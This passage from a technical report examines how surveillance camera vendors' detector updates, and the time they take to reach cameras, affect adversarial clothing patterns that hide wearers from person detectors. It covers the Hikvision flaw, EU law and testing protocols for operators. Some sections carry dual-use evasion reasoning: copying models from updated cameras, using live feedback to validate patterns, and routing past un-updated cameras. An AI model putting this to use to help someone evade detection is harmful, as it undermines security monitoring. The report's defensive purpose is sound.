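Deliberate fixes produced the largest measured gains, but an untargeted change was sometimes enough. Deepglint's 2019 algorithm handled masks better than any algorithm submitted after the pandemic began, and later face-recognition models defeated Fawkes and LowKey without being designed to. Operators therefore can't judge an update's value by whether its release notes mention adversarial patterns.

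In both the Mobileye and Windows Hello cases, who benefited depended on the hardware they had. Surveillance cameras could have the same problem if a more resistant model is too large to run on older cameras, or if a cross-check needs a sensor they lack. Two cameras on the same contract, both listed as up to date, could then respond differently to the same adversarial shirt.

The evidence is weakest on new attacks. NIST's masks were fixed, McAfee tested the newer camera only briefly, and SySS's 2017 results cover one kind of print. In these comparisons, newer products resisted attacks that had worked on older ones, but it remains unclear how they would perform against an attacker who had studied the new version.

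## How long updates take to arrive, and how fast new patterns follow

An update protects a camera only from when the camera starts running it until someone prints a pattern that defeats the new version. How long an adversarial shirt stays useful depends on how quickly vendors' updates reach cameras and how quickly attackers produce new patterns. Delays have been measured for security fixes, but there is very little public information on how quickly new detector models reach cameras.

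### From a missed person to an installed update

A vendor can't start work until somebody notices the pattern, and the software raises no alarm when it misses a person. A designer may publicise the pattern, as Swearingen did with the Yaris. Otherwise, staff may find it when they search footage of an incident and see a person the software didn't mark. To use invented numbers, if staff checked one in every thousand passers-by at random and a single wearer passed twice a day, they would take 500 days on average to find the wearer. The kind of cross-check described earlier could reduce this to a day, provided someone reads the warnings.

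The vendor then needs pictures of the pattern. If the designer has published it, engineers can start immediately. If the engineers have only a camera's recording, they must reconstruct the pattern from footage in which it is creased and possibly blurred. The recorder may already have deleted the best footage. The Frigate configuration described earlier, for example, keeps video of an undetected person for only a week.

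Retraining is probably one of the shorter steps. PBCAT's training took about two days on eight graphics cards, once a suitable backbone existed. Validation could easily take longer, because the vendor has to test the new model on ordinary footage, on older patterns that might start working again, and on every type of camera that will run it. Huttunen's estimate of days for the whole process is plausible for one model on one server, but it seems optimistic for a vendor with dozens of camera types, because each type's processor may need its own compressed version of the network.

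After release, the delay depends mainly on where the detector runs and who has to install it.

| Detector runs on | Who acts after release | What can keep an old model in use | Can an attacker copy the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Vendor | A customer's choice to stay on a fixed version | Not from a camera |
| Cameras, updated remotely | Vendor, sometimes with the operator's approval | Lost connection, updates switched off, or a processor that is too weak | Possibly, from any updated camera |
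| Cameras, updated by hand | Operator or installer | Any of these, or nobody installing the file | Possibly, from a camera or the published file |

A vendor that runs the detector on its own servers can replace one model and change the results for every customer the same day. A faulty model would reach all of them just as quickly. On a system like Flock's, though, that speed doesn't help if the failing detector runs on the camera.

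Updates take longest to reach cameras that are updated by hand. Paul Bischoff of the technology site Comparitech explained in Threatpost's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Access to Chinese Surveillance Cameras* that users must download and install the updates themselves, and that many may never hear about them. The device may also not show that it is out of date.

### Five years of one Hikvision flaw

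The best-documented delays concern CVE-2021-36260, a flaw in the web server of cameras and recorders made by Hikvision, a large Chinese manufacturer. It let an outsider take control of a device over the network. A researcher found the flaw in June 2021 and reported it to Hikvision. The company published its *Security Notification* (2021) and the corrected firmware in September, about three months after the discovery.

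A more recent case took about as long. According to Хакер's *TP-Link патчит уязвимость в десятках моделей камер видеонаблюдения* (2026), a Russian news article, a researcher found a password-reset flaw in TP-Link's VIGI cameras in October 2025, and the company had fixed it by the following January. In both cases, the vendor had a researcher's description of the fault, so the three months don't include the time a vendor would need to notice a pattern that nobody had reported.

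Hikvision then relied on others to install its fix. In a letter, it asked its partners to work with their customers to install the new firmware. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also urged users to install it in *RCE Vulnerability in Hikvision Cameras (CVE-2021-36260)* (2021). The security company Rapid7 notes that Hikvision meanwhile kept revising its list of affected versions, with one revision as late as 31 December. An operator that checked the list only in September could have wrongly concluded that its cameras needed no update.

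Code for exploiting the flaw was public by October 2021, within six weeks of the fix and before many operators had installed it. CISA later gave federal agencies until 24 January 2022 to install the update, 127 days after its release. In July 2022, the security company CYFIRMA examined a sample of about 285,000 Hikvision devices and found more than 80,000 still vulnerable (*Thousands of Hikvision Cameras are still vulnerable and can be potentially exploited*). Dark Reading's *Thousands of Organizations Remain at Risk From Critical Zero-Click IP Camera Bug* reported that users of affected devices still included at least some federal agencies.

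By CYFIRMA's figures, 28 percent of the sampled cameras were at risk ten months after the fix. The share of affected cameras that were unpatched may have been higher, since the sample may have included models that never had the flaw. The sample also covered only cameras reachable from the internet, and those on closed networks may be better or worse maintained.

In July 2025, Baines, in *Novel Use of "mount" Spotted in Hikvision Attacks*, put the number of "potentially vulnerable" devices at over one million. He took this figure from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, without testing each device, so it does not show that the number of unpatched cameras had grown twelvefold since CYFIRMA's count.

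Other recent figures measure attempted attacks. The security company SonicWall recorded 67 million attempts against a single Hikvision flaw in the UK during 2025, according to TechRadar's *'Zombie Tech continues to haunt UK networks'*, which doesn't identify the flaw. GreyNoise's *Spike in Attacks Targeting Digital Video Recorders in Ukraine* (2026) describes a surge of attempts on CVE-2021-36260 from 23 September to 1 October 2026, almost all from four internet addresses. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* says the researchers don't know whether any camera was compromised. Attackers evidently still thought the flaw worth trying five years after the fix, but one scanner can make many attempts without finding a vulnerable camera.

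#### Would a new detector arrive any sooner?

These delays all concern security fixes, and a new detector model could arrive faster or slower. Some vendors may be able to send model files separately from the rest of the firmware, and customers may welcome an update if they expect fewer false alarms. But a detector's weakness to a printed shirt rarely comes with a severity score or a government deadline. Operators who are satisfied with their current detector also have a reason to wait, because a new one may behave differently on ordinary footage.

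Nobody could repeat CYFIRMA's count for detector models without the vendors' help. An outsider can often recognise a vulnerable web server from its replies over the internet, but can't identify a detector's weights that way.

### Update duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make security support a condition of selling connected products, including most cameras, in the EU. The law has been in force since December 2024, but its main duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Some products affected by the Hikvision flaw dated from 2016, so five years of support would have been ending at about the time the company released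 the fix.

Annex I of the European Union's rules also requires manufacturers to make vulnerabilities fixable through security updates, which must install automatically by default where applicable. This addresses the problem Bischoff described, although an operator may still turn automatic installation off.

The duties will be slow to reach cameras that are already installed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified afterwards, in a way that affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. A camera sold in 2026 could therefore remain in use into the 2030s without its manufacturer ever having to provide the operator with automatic updates.

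Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and do cover older products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. These duties set no deadline for producing the fix, and the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, which may take longer for an adversarial pattern than all the steps that follow.

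It is also unclear whether a detector's weakness to a pattern counts as a vulnerability under the Act, which defines one as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Read broadly, this could include a detector's failure to detect people in a certain shirt. For products that are also high-risk AI systems, the European Union expects the manufacturer's risk assessment to consider "adversarial attacks", which it gives as an example of an AI-specific vulnerability. That supports the broad reading. But a manufacturer could judge the risk small and leave the detector unchanged, and a simple person detector may not be a high-risk system.

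The manufacturer's label for an update may matter more in practice. In the negotiations over the law, Parliament wanted manufacturers to distinguish security updates from functionality updates where feasible, according to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. The distinction lets operators install urgent fixes without accepting new features. But if a vendor classed a retrained detector as a functionality update, the web-server fix could install automatically while the detector would not install until someone approved it.

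When detection runs on a server, the law treats the server as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the camera needs it to perform one of its functions. Standalone cloud services are generally not covered (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). An operator who buys cameras from one company and video analysis from another might therefore have a legal right to updates for the cameras but not for the detector.

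### What sets the attacker's delay

After an update, an attacker usually spends less time computing a replacement pattern than getting a model to compute it on, printing the pattern and testing it.

A vendor that puts the new detector on cameras gives attackers a chance to copy it, as hackers did with Flock's. Encrypting the model file makes copying harder. Running the detector only on the vendor's servers protects it more, since an attacker who opens up a camera won't find the model.

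If the vendor's next detector is based on a version of YOLO that is already public, the attacker can prepare a pattern before the update exists, so there may be no delay. But an attacker who doesn't know which model the vendor installed can't be sure that the pattern works, as with Weckert and the Berlin police cameras.

Feedback from a live camera can settle that question, but how quickly depends on who owns the camera. The owner of a home camera that sends notifications, like the Mozilla Foundation's reviewer, can repeat a test the day after an update, while a passer-by at Kotbusser Tor gets no such signal. Being confident in a pattern also requires many passes, because one that fails on one pass in ten still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 29 in a row, assuming the passes are independent. Making 29 passes takes an afternoon on a home camera, but a month for someone who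 can observe only one result a day, for example through a contact at the operator.

Attackers can respond fastest to updates for products that anyone can buy, because a buyer receives the update, the model and the feedback together. Nobody has published a measurement of how long attackers take to produce a new pattern after a surveillance product is updated.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Let $U$ be the number of days from a pattern's first use until an update stops it, and $R$ the number of days from then until the attacker has a working replacement. If the cycle repeats with the same delays, the attacker has a working pattern for this share of the time:

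$$\text{share}=\frac{U}{U+R}$$

If an update takes 120 days to arrive and a replacement pattern then takes 14, attackers have a working pattern for 120 of every 134 days, or about 90 percent of the time. If an equally good update takes 14 days and the replacement 120, they have one for 14 of every 134 days, or about 10 percent.

Faster updates help little against a fast attacker. If the attacker needs 14 days to develop a new pattern, cutting the update time from 120 days to 60 reduces the share of time the attack works only from 90 to 81 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, the vendor would have to notice the pattern, retrain the detector and install it everywhere in about a day and a half. If the attacker needs 120 days, the vendor can reach about the same level with a two-week update. Keeping the new model out of the attacker's hands can therefore help more than releasing it sooner.

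The formula holds only if the attacker starts work after the update has reached the camera. An attacker who can copy the model from the first updated camera may start sooner. If a camera installs the update 60 days after release and the attacker needs 14 days from release, the new pattern is ready 46 days before the old one stops working there. That camera is never protected, even though every step of the update worked.

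The formula also treats an update as a complete fix, which the laboratory results rarely support. Suppose the update takes 14 days, a replacement pattern takes another 120, and the old pattern keeps a fifth of its effect during those 120 days. The attacker's average success rate over the whole cycle is then (14 + 0.2 × 120)/134, or about 28 percent of its pre-update level, compared with 10 percent if the update stopped the pattern completely.

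Cameras that never receive the update raise the average further. Take the case with a 14-day update and a 120-day replacement, treat the update as a complete fix again, and suppose that 30 percent of cameras stay on the old model. The old pattern always works on those, so the average over all cameras is

$$0.30\times 1+0.70\times\frac{14}{134}\approx 0.37$$

or 37 percent. The neglected cameras account for 30 of the 37 percentage points. Even an instant update for all the others couldn't bring the average below 30 percent.

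### Why cameras fail together

An average over cameras is useful to an operator who cares about one doorway, but a person crossing a city has to evade every camera on the way. If a route passes five cameras chosen independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of running the old model, the chance that all five run it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. On these assumptions, at least one updated camera would almost always detect someone wearing a shirt designed to fool the old model.

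That holds only while the wearer has no working replacement. For 14 days of each 134-day cycle, the current pattern also defeats the updated cameras, and so defeats all five. Over the whole cycle, the wearer passes the route undetected about 10.7 percent of the time, nearly all of it during those 14 days.

One operator's cameras tend to miss updates together, so treating them as independent is the larger error. Operators tend to buy cameras in batches from one vendor, through one installer, and manage them under one maintenance contract. If nobody renews the contract, or someone turns off automatic updates in a central control panel, every camera on the site stays on the old model. CYFIRMA's 80,000 vulnerable devices belonged to more than 2,300 organisations, an average of about 35 each. This is consistent with whole sites going without updates, but proving it would require a count of the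 updated devices at the same organisations.

Modest clustering changes the result substantially. Suppose one operator in four never updates any camera, while the rest miss about 7 percent of theirs. If all operators have the same number of cameras, about 30 percent of cameras still run the old model, as before. But the chance that five cameras from one randomly chosen operator are all out of date rises from 0.24 percent to about 25 percent.

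Buying different models may not make the cameras independent either. The Hikvision flaw affected more than 70 models, according to SecurityWeek. Hikvision's advisory lists recorders sold under the HiLook and HiWatch names with the same affected versions as some of its own, which suggests they share firmware. Two differently branded cameras could similarly share a detector, in which case a pattern that still works after an update on one would probably still work after the same update on the other.

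People who want to avoid detection choose their routes deliberately. Someone who knows that a car park still has its original cameras can walk through it, however many cameras have been updated elsewhere in the city.

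## How operators can test an update, and what they need besides it

An operator can test how an update changes a pattern's effect by filming the same scenes with the old and new software. The filming has to start before the update because the camera may not accept the old version afterwards. An operator with two cameras of the same type could instead mount them side by side and update only one.

### Four sets of walks

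Volunteers walk past the camera on set routes, at several distances and angles, by day and by night. They repeat every route in ordinary clothes, with a plain grey patch, with known patterns, and with new patterns that an independent laboratory has computed to fool the software version being tested. The table gives invented results for 100 walks of each kind.

| What the volunteer wears | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
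|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 2 | 3 |
| Plain grey patch | 12 | 10 |
| Known pattern | 80 | 24 |
| New pattern from the laboratory | 85 | 60 |

The walks in ordinary clothes test normal detection. The new version missed one more person than the old one, which could easily be chance. A larger increase in missed people would mean that the vendor had made the system more resistant to adversarial patterns but worse at detecting people in ordinary clothes.

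The grey patch has the same size and position as the pattern, so it measures the effect of covering alone. The known pattern hid 68 more people than the grey patch did on the old version and 14 more on the new version, so the update removed about four fifths of the effect of the pattern's design. Adding a patch in a second plain colour would guard against misleading results if a detector is sensitive to mid-grey.

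Leaving out this control can distort the result considerably. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) pasted a patch made on YOLOv2 into pedestrian photographs. The patch lowered YOLOv2's AP by 75 points and DETR's by 49, so it seemed to keep 65 percent of its effect on DETR. But random noise of the same size lowered YOLOv2's AP by 8 points and DETR's by 22. After subtracting these drops, the patch kept only 39 percent of its effect.

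The new patterns show whether the detector has become harder to fool or has only learned to recognise particular prints. In the invented results, someone with access to the new model could still go undetected on 60 walks in 100. The laboratory should put the same effort into attacking each version, so that any difference in the results comes from the models. To do this, it needs the vendor's model, which the vendor will probably share only under a confidentiality agreement. It should also keep the new patterns secret and give the operator only the counts, because a leaked pattern could work on every camera running that version.

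In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) explains why tests with known attacks are not enough. Researchers have often published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and others have then broken those defences with stronger ones. One group bypassed 13 published defences, and another bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial inputs. NIST therefore calls for tests against strong adaptive attacks, and suggests that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it. A vendor's assurance that an update "stops known patterns" covers only the third row of the table.

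#### Keeping the comparison fair

Only the software should change between the two rounds of filming. A lower confidence threshold could explain an apparent improvement, so the operator should record the threshold and model version each time and, if possible, test the new model at both the old and new thresholds.

The laboratory has to test the version of the model that runs on the camera. Vendors often compress a model for a small processor by storing its weights as less precise numbers, which is called quantisation. NIST warns that a compressed model inherits the original's weaknesses and gains others from the rounding. A good result for the full-size model on a server may therefore not hold for the camera.

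Running both versions on the same recording removes differences in light or walking speed. But it doesn't test the camera's adjustments to exposure and compression, which an update may also change, so the operator needs live walks as well. In both tests, the operator should count tracks or alerts as well as boxes, to include the effect of any added checks.

The operator should also run the false-alarm test suggested earlier, with each pattern on a wall or a parked car, because a detector that mistakes the pattern itself for a person would do well on all four sets of walks.

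### Why the patterns have to be printed

Pasting patterns into stored photographs is cheaper than hiring volunteers, but printing can remove most of a pattern's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used two published attacks to make patches for five objects, including a cup, a stop sign and a small model car. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Pasting a patch into the image lowered it to 0.66, but printing the same patch and attaching it to the object lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop.

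The researchers used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, yet more than 99 percent of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the prints. The cameras also added variation. When the researchers photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant conditions, an average of 78 percent of pixels changed from one picture to the next, although many of those changes may have been tiny.

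These results probably exaggerate the usual loss. Biton and colleagues ran both attacks at their default settings, and they had little reason to improve the ordinary method because they were proposing a different way to make patches. Guesmi and colleagues simulated creases while designing their T-shirt patches, which lost much less effectiveness when transferred to fabric.

A badly printed pattern can make an update look effective when the print would have failed on the old version too. A known pattern's failure on the new version is evidence about the update only if the same print has already worked on the old version under the same conditions.

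#### What digital tests can hide

Simple digital tests can also make a good update look poor. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a more realistic digital test from 14,651 road signs in street photographs. They worked out how a sticker would look on each sign, given its angle and lighting, and compared this test with the simpler method of pasting a drawing of a sign onto a background.

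They tested ordinary and adversarially trained detectors with patches computed against each one. For Faster R-CNN and a patch 25 centimetres square, the attack success rate in the simple test fell from 73.1 percent before adversarial training to 43.9 percent after it, a reduction of 40 percent. In the realistic test, the rate fell from 39.2 to 5.1 percent, a reduction of 87 percent. An operator who relied on the simple test might have rejected a useful update.

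Light mattered more than viewing angle. When Hingun and colleagues left out the adjustment for light, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on one detector and 14 on another. They were surprised by how strong the adversarially trained detectors were, and called for more research before anyone relies on that strength. REAP is a digital test, so it can help operators choose which patterns to print but can't replace testing the printed patterns.

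Simulating the light in software can still give a misleading measure of how well a patch works. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2024) used a lamp to change the colour of the light on an indoor scene, then imitated the change in software as closely as they could. With a patch in view, YOLOv3 had a mean AP of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, which made the patch look much stronger than it was.

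They also fixed the camera's exposure and brightened the room. The printed patch stopped working once the image was overexposed, while the digital one worked at every brightness. In a trial at noon in harsh sun, the patch could therefore fail because of the light, and the operator could wrongly credit the update. Dimmer light hardly weakened the printed patch, so an overcast day or the evening would be a harder test.

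#### A repeatable physical test

People never walk past a camera exactly the same way twice, so Bagley and colleagues used life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, with a screen in front of each to display the patches. This let them change the patch without moving anything else. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, and included a blank screen and random noise as controls.

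The patches generally became less effective with distance, but the decline was irregular, with large jumps. Testing at a single distance could therefore make a patch look much more or less effective than it is. The detector also became less confident about cut-outs without a patch as distance increased, so the operator needs a separate baseline for each distance.

In the same study, patches made on YOLOv2 often worked on other detectors when pasted into images. Bagley and colleagues also tried this with physical patches, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". After an update, an old pattern also has to work on a detector it wasn't made on, which is some reason to expect digital survival ratios to overstate how well a print will last. Without figures, the size of the difference is unknown.

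A screen gives off light and doesn't crease, so a cut-out can't show how a sweatshirt performs. An operator could use cut-outs to compare software versions at many angles, then check the most important results with fewer walks by volunteers.

### How many walks are enough

Suppose the new version detects the volunteer on all 20 walks with a known pattern. That sounds conclusive, but a detector with a modest miss rate could do the same by luck. If $m$ is the true miss rate and the walks are independent, the chance of no misses in 20 is $(1-m)^{20}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

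$$m=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

The detector could therefore still miss about one wearer in seven. To bring the limit down to 5 percent, the operator needs 59 walks without a miss, and for 1 percent it needs 299. Each walk counts as one trial, however many frames the camera takes, because those frames share the same person, route and light.

Operators need fewer test walks if they run both versions on the same recordings. For example, suppose the old version misses 16 of 20 volunteers and the new one misses 8, because the new version finds nine people the old one missed and misses one the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

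The one new miss is a negative flip. Repeating that walk several times would show whether it was chance or a new weakness, for instance at one particular angle.

### From frames to tracks

Vendors may report how often the new model finds a person in a single frame, but an operator needs to know how often the system notices someone who walks past. Suppose an update raises detection of a patterned shirt from 5 to 30 percent of frames, and the person is in view for 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection is

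$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 64\%\quad\text{before, and}\quad 1-(1-0.30)^{20}\approx 99.9\%\quad\text{after.}$$

On this calculation, a detector that misses the shirt's wearer in 70 percent of frames almost never misses them entirely. This is too optimistic, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so misses tend to occur together.

A rough correction is to treat the 20 frames as four independent attempts, assuming the view changes only every five frames and the detector gives the same result for all five.

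One detection may not be enough either. Frigate's median rule, for instance, requires good detections in more than half the frames. The table shows how much the two assumptions matter.

| What the system needs | How the frames behave | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 20 independent frames | 64% | 99.9% |
| One detection | Four groups of five identical frames | 19% | 76% |
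| Detections in more than half the frames | 20 independent frames | Under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Detections in more than half the frames | Four groups of five identical frames | Under 0.1% | 8.4% |

The same detector improvement can make one system almost certain to pick up the wearer while another still misses them almost every time. An operator of the second kind of system could gain more by changing the tracking rule than by waiting for a better model, though the change would produce more false tracks.

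### Running the new model on old footage

An operator can find people whom a pattern hid from the old model by running both models on the same stored footage and listing everyone whom only the new one detects. Most of them will probably be ordinary misses, such as people who were far away or half hidden. But staff who check the list may find a patterned garment that nobody had reported, which the vendor can use for training.

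The operator has to keep the recording until the update arrives. If someone passes a camera once a week for the 120 days before the new model is ready, and the operator keeps video for 30 days, only about four of the 17 visits will still be on file. If the recorder saves video only when the detector reports a person, there may be no footage at all.

Keeping more video costs money. At 4 megabits a second, a typical rate for a high-resolution camera, 30 days of continuous recording take about 1.3 terabytes, or 130 terabytes for 100 cameras. One graphics processor analysing 500 frames a second would take 30 days to search the video from all 100 cameras if the operator samples five frames from each second of video. Sampling one frame a second cuts this to six days but could miss someone who crosses the picture quickly.

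The operator also needs a copy of the new model that runs on stored video. A vendor that runs its detector only on cameras may not offer one, so the operator should ask before buying.

Legal limits on retention can prevent an operator from keeping a long video archive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and the chance of a better detector is a weak reason for keeping footage of everyone. Searching old video with newer software may also go beyond the purpose for which the operator recorded it, particularly if the newer software recognises faces and the old software only counted people.

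Reprocessing mainly helps investigators. It may show who entered a warehouse last month, but too late for a guard to respond. An operator that relies on live alerts needs protection that works while the person is still there.

### Sensors, staff and counts

A second sensor can provide that protection, depending on how the vendor uses it. NIST warns that combining several kinds of input in one model doesn't necessarily make it more robust, and that an attack on just one input can still succeed. Researchers have also devised attacks on several inputs at once. A separate thermal detector that raises its own warning avoids part of this problem, because the warning doesn't depend on the visible-light model's output. The operator should test it with the same garments, since thick clothing may also hide some body heat.

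A patterned shirt doesn't fool human reviewers, but they can't watch everything, so it helps to send them the cases where the software is unsure. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed such cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of computed patterns. Operators should therefore also test the software with umbrellas, large bags and hoods, which may be more common than adversarial shirts.

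This kind of review works only if the software keeps uncertain detections that fall below the threshold. If it discards them, the operator could ask the vendor to log them for a few days, then have staff review those near entrances.

Operators can also check daily counts of people for a sudden drop after an update, which can reveal a faulty release. If about 1,000 people pass a camera each day, a 10 percent drop would stand out. But random variation alone will often change the total by 30 or more, so if the system missed one person wearing an adversarial pattern, the total would not show it.

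Matching individual events is much more sensitive. If a door opens or someone uses a badge and the camera reports no person, the system can raise a warning at once. A car park can do the same with its barrier. These checks use equipment that an adversarial shirt can't affect, but they cover only places with a door, gate or barrier, and a faulty door switch will cause false warnings.

### What to put in the contract

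Operators usually can't see when the model changes, so the contract can require the vendor to notify them of every change to the weights, threshold or added checks, and to give the model its own version number, separate from the firmware's. The notice should come early enough for the operator to film the "before" walks.

The operator also needs permission to test, because a licence that forbids reverse engineering or the publication of results could otherwise stop a laboratory from computing new patterns. As a compromise, the vendor could give the laboratory access to the model on the vendor's premises, which would keep the model off outside computers.

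Other useful contract terms are a right to return to the previous version if the new one fails, a deadline for dealing with a reported pattern, and a retest after every model change. The retest should include all the earlier patterns, since a later update can undo a fix. A small operator may lack the bargaining power for these terms or the money for a laboratory, but several councils or shops with the same cameras could share one test.

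A full test of every release may be more than the risk justifies. A shop that counts customers could limit itself to walks in ordinary clothes and a check of its totals, while an airport might want all four sets. Testing also delays the update, and the old patterns keep working until it is installed, which could be two months. Updating a few cameras first would let the operator test the new version while limiting the damage if it is worse.

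### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

The closest thing to a security notice for this problem is note VU#425163 from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The note, published in March 2020 and last updated that June, describes a general weakness of neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern detectors. CERT/CC says it knows of no "specific practical solution".

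The note advises developers to train and test models with adversarial inputs and to add other protections around them. It says that this training makes a model much harder to attack but doesn't guarantee its safety, and that preprocessing the input doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it. Later tests by Zheng and colleagues partly support the claim about preprocessing, since attackers got past most filters but a few filters kept some of their effect.

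CERT/CC notified no vendors and lists no products because the weakness is so general. An operator who searches a vulnerability database for its camera model therefore won't find this note, and can't tell from the lack of a listed flaw whether a pattern works against that camera.

NIST reaches a similar view in its more recent taxonomy, which lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. The other two are formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's outputs for many noisy copies of an input. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time. NIST also says the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. An operator should assume that two vendors' robustness scores can't be compared either, unless one laboratory tested both products.

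Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this advice a legal duty for high-risk systems. They must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers adversarial patterns. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a vendor and an operator could disagree about what level is appropriate.

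The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

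Many surveillance detectors may not come under Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A camera that only counts people or detects cars doesn't do this, even if the police own it. If the same detector supplies faces to a recognition system, the vendor of the whole system would also have to consider the detector's weaknesses.

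Under Article 111(2), most camera systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Retraining a detector may count as a significant change in some cases but not others, and a vendor that wants to avoid the new duties would have a reason to keep its updates small. Until this is clearer, an operator gets more certain protection from its contract than from these rules.

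### False alarms and the people on camera

Stronger detection isn't always worthwhile, because most of the warnings it adds may be false. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a group of cameras in a day, 10 of them wearing adversarial patterns. A check that flags 80 percent of those 10 and only 0.1 percent of everyone else would produce 8 correct warnings and about 100 false ones.

Even a correct warning shows only that someone's clothes interfered with the software. People may wear such a pattern as a protest, for privacy or because they like it, and searching them because of a warning would punish them for a defect in the operator's equipment. Staff will do less harm if they treat the warning as a fault report and look at the picture than if they stop the person.

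Longer retention affects even more people. Keeping footage for 120 days instead of 30, so that a later model can search it, means holding four times as much video of everyone who passes. That may be reasonable at the gate of a power station but hard to justify in a shopping street. An operator could instead preserve footage only after a reported incident, but it would then lose the chance to find patterns nobody has noticed.

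Operators can protect the public's privacy during the tests. Volunteers can do the walks in a closed car park with a camera of the same model, and the laboratory needs no recordings of strangers. Only the final check on normal detection has to use the real site, and the operator can delete that video once it has the counts.

NIST also warns that making a model more robust can make it less fair and less accurate. The walks in ordinary clothes should therefore include wheelchair users, people in headscarves or long robes, and people with different skin colours. The average miss rate can barely change even when misses rise sharply for one of these groups. If the system opens doors or stops machinery when it detects a person, those misses would leave people shut out or in danger.
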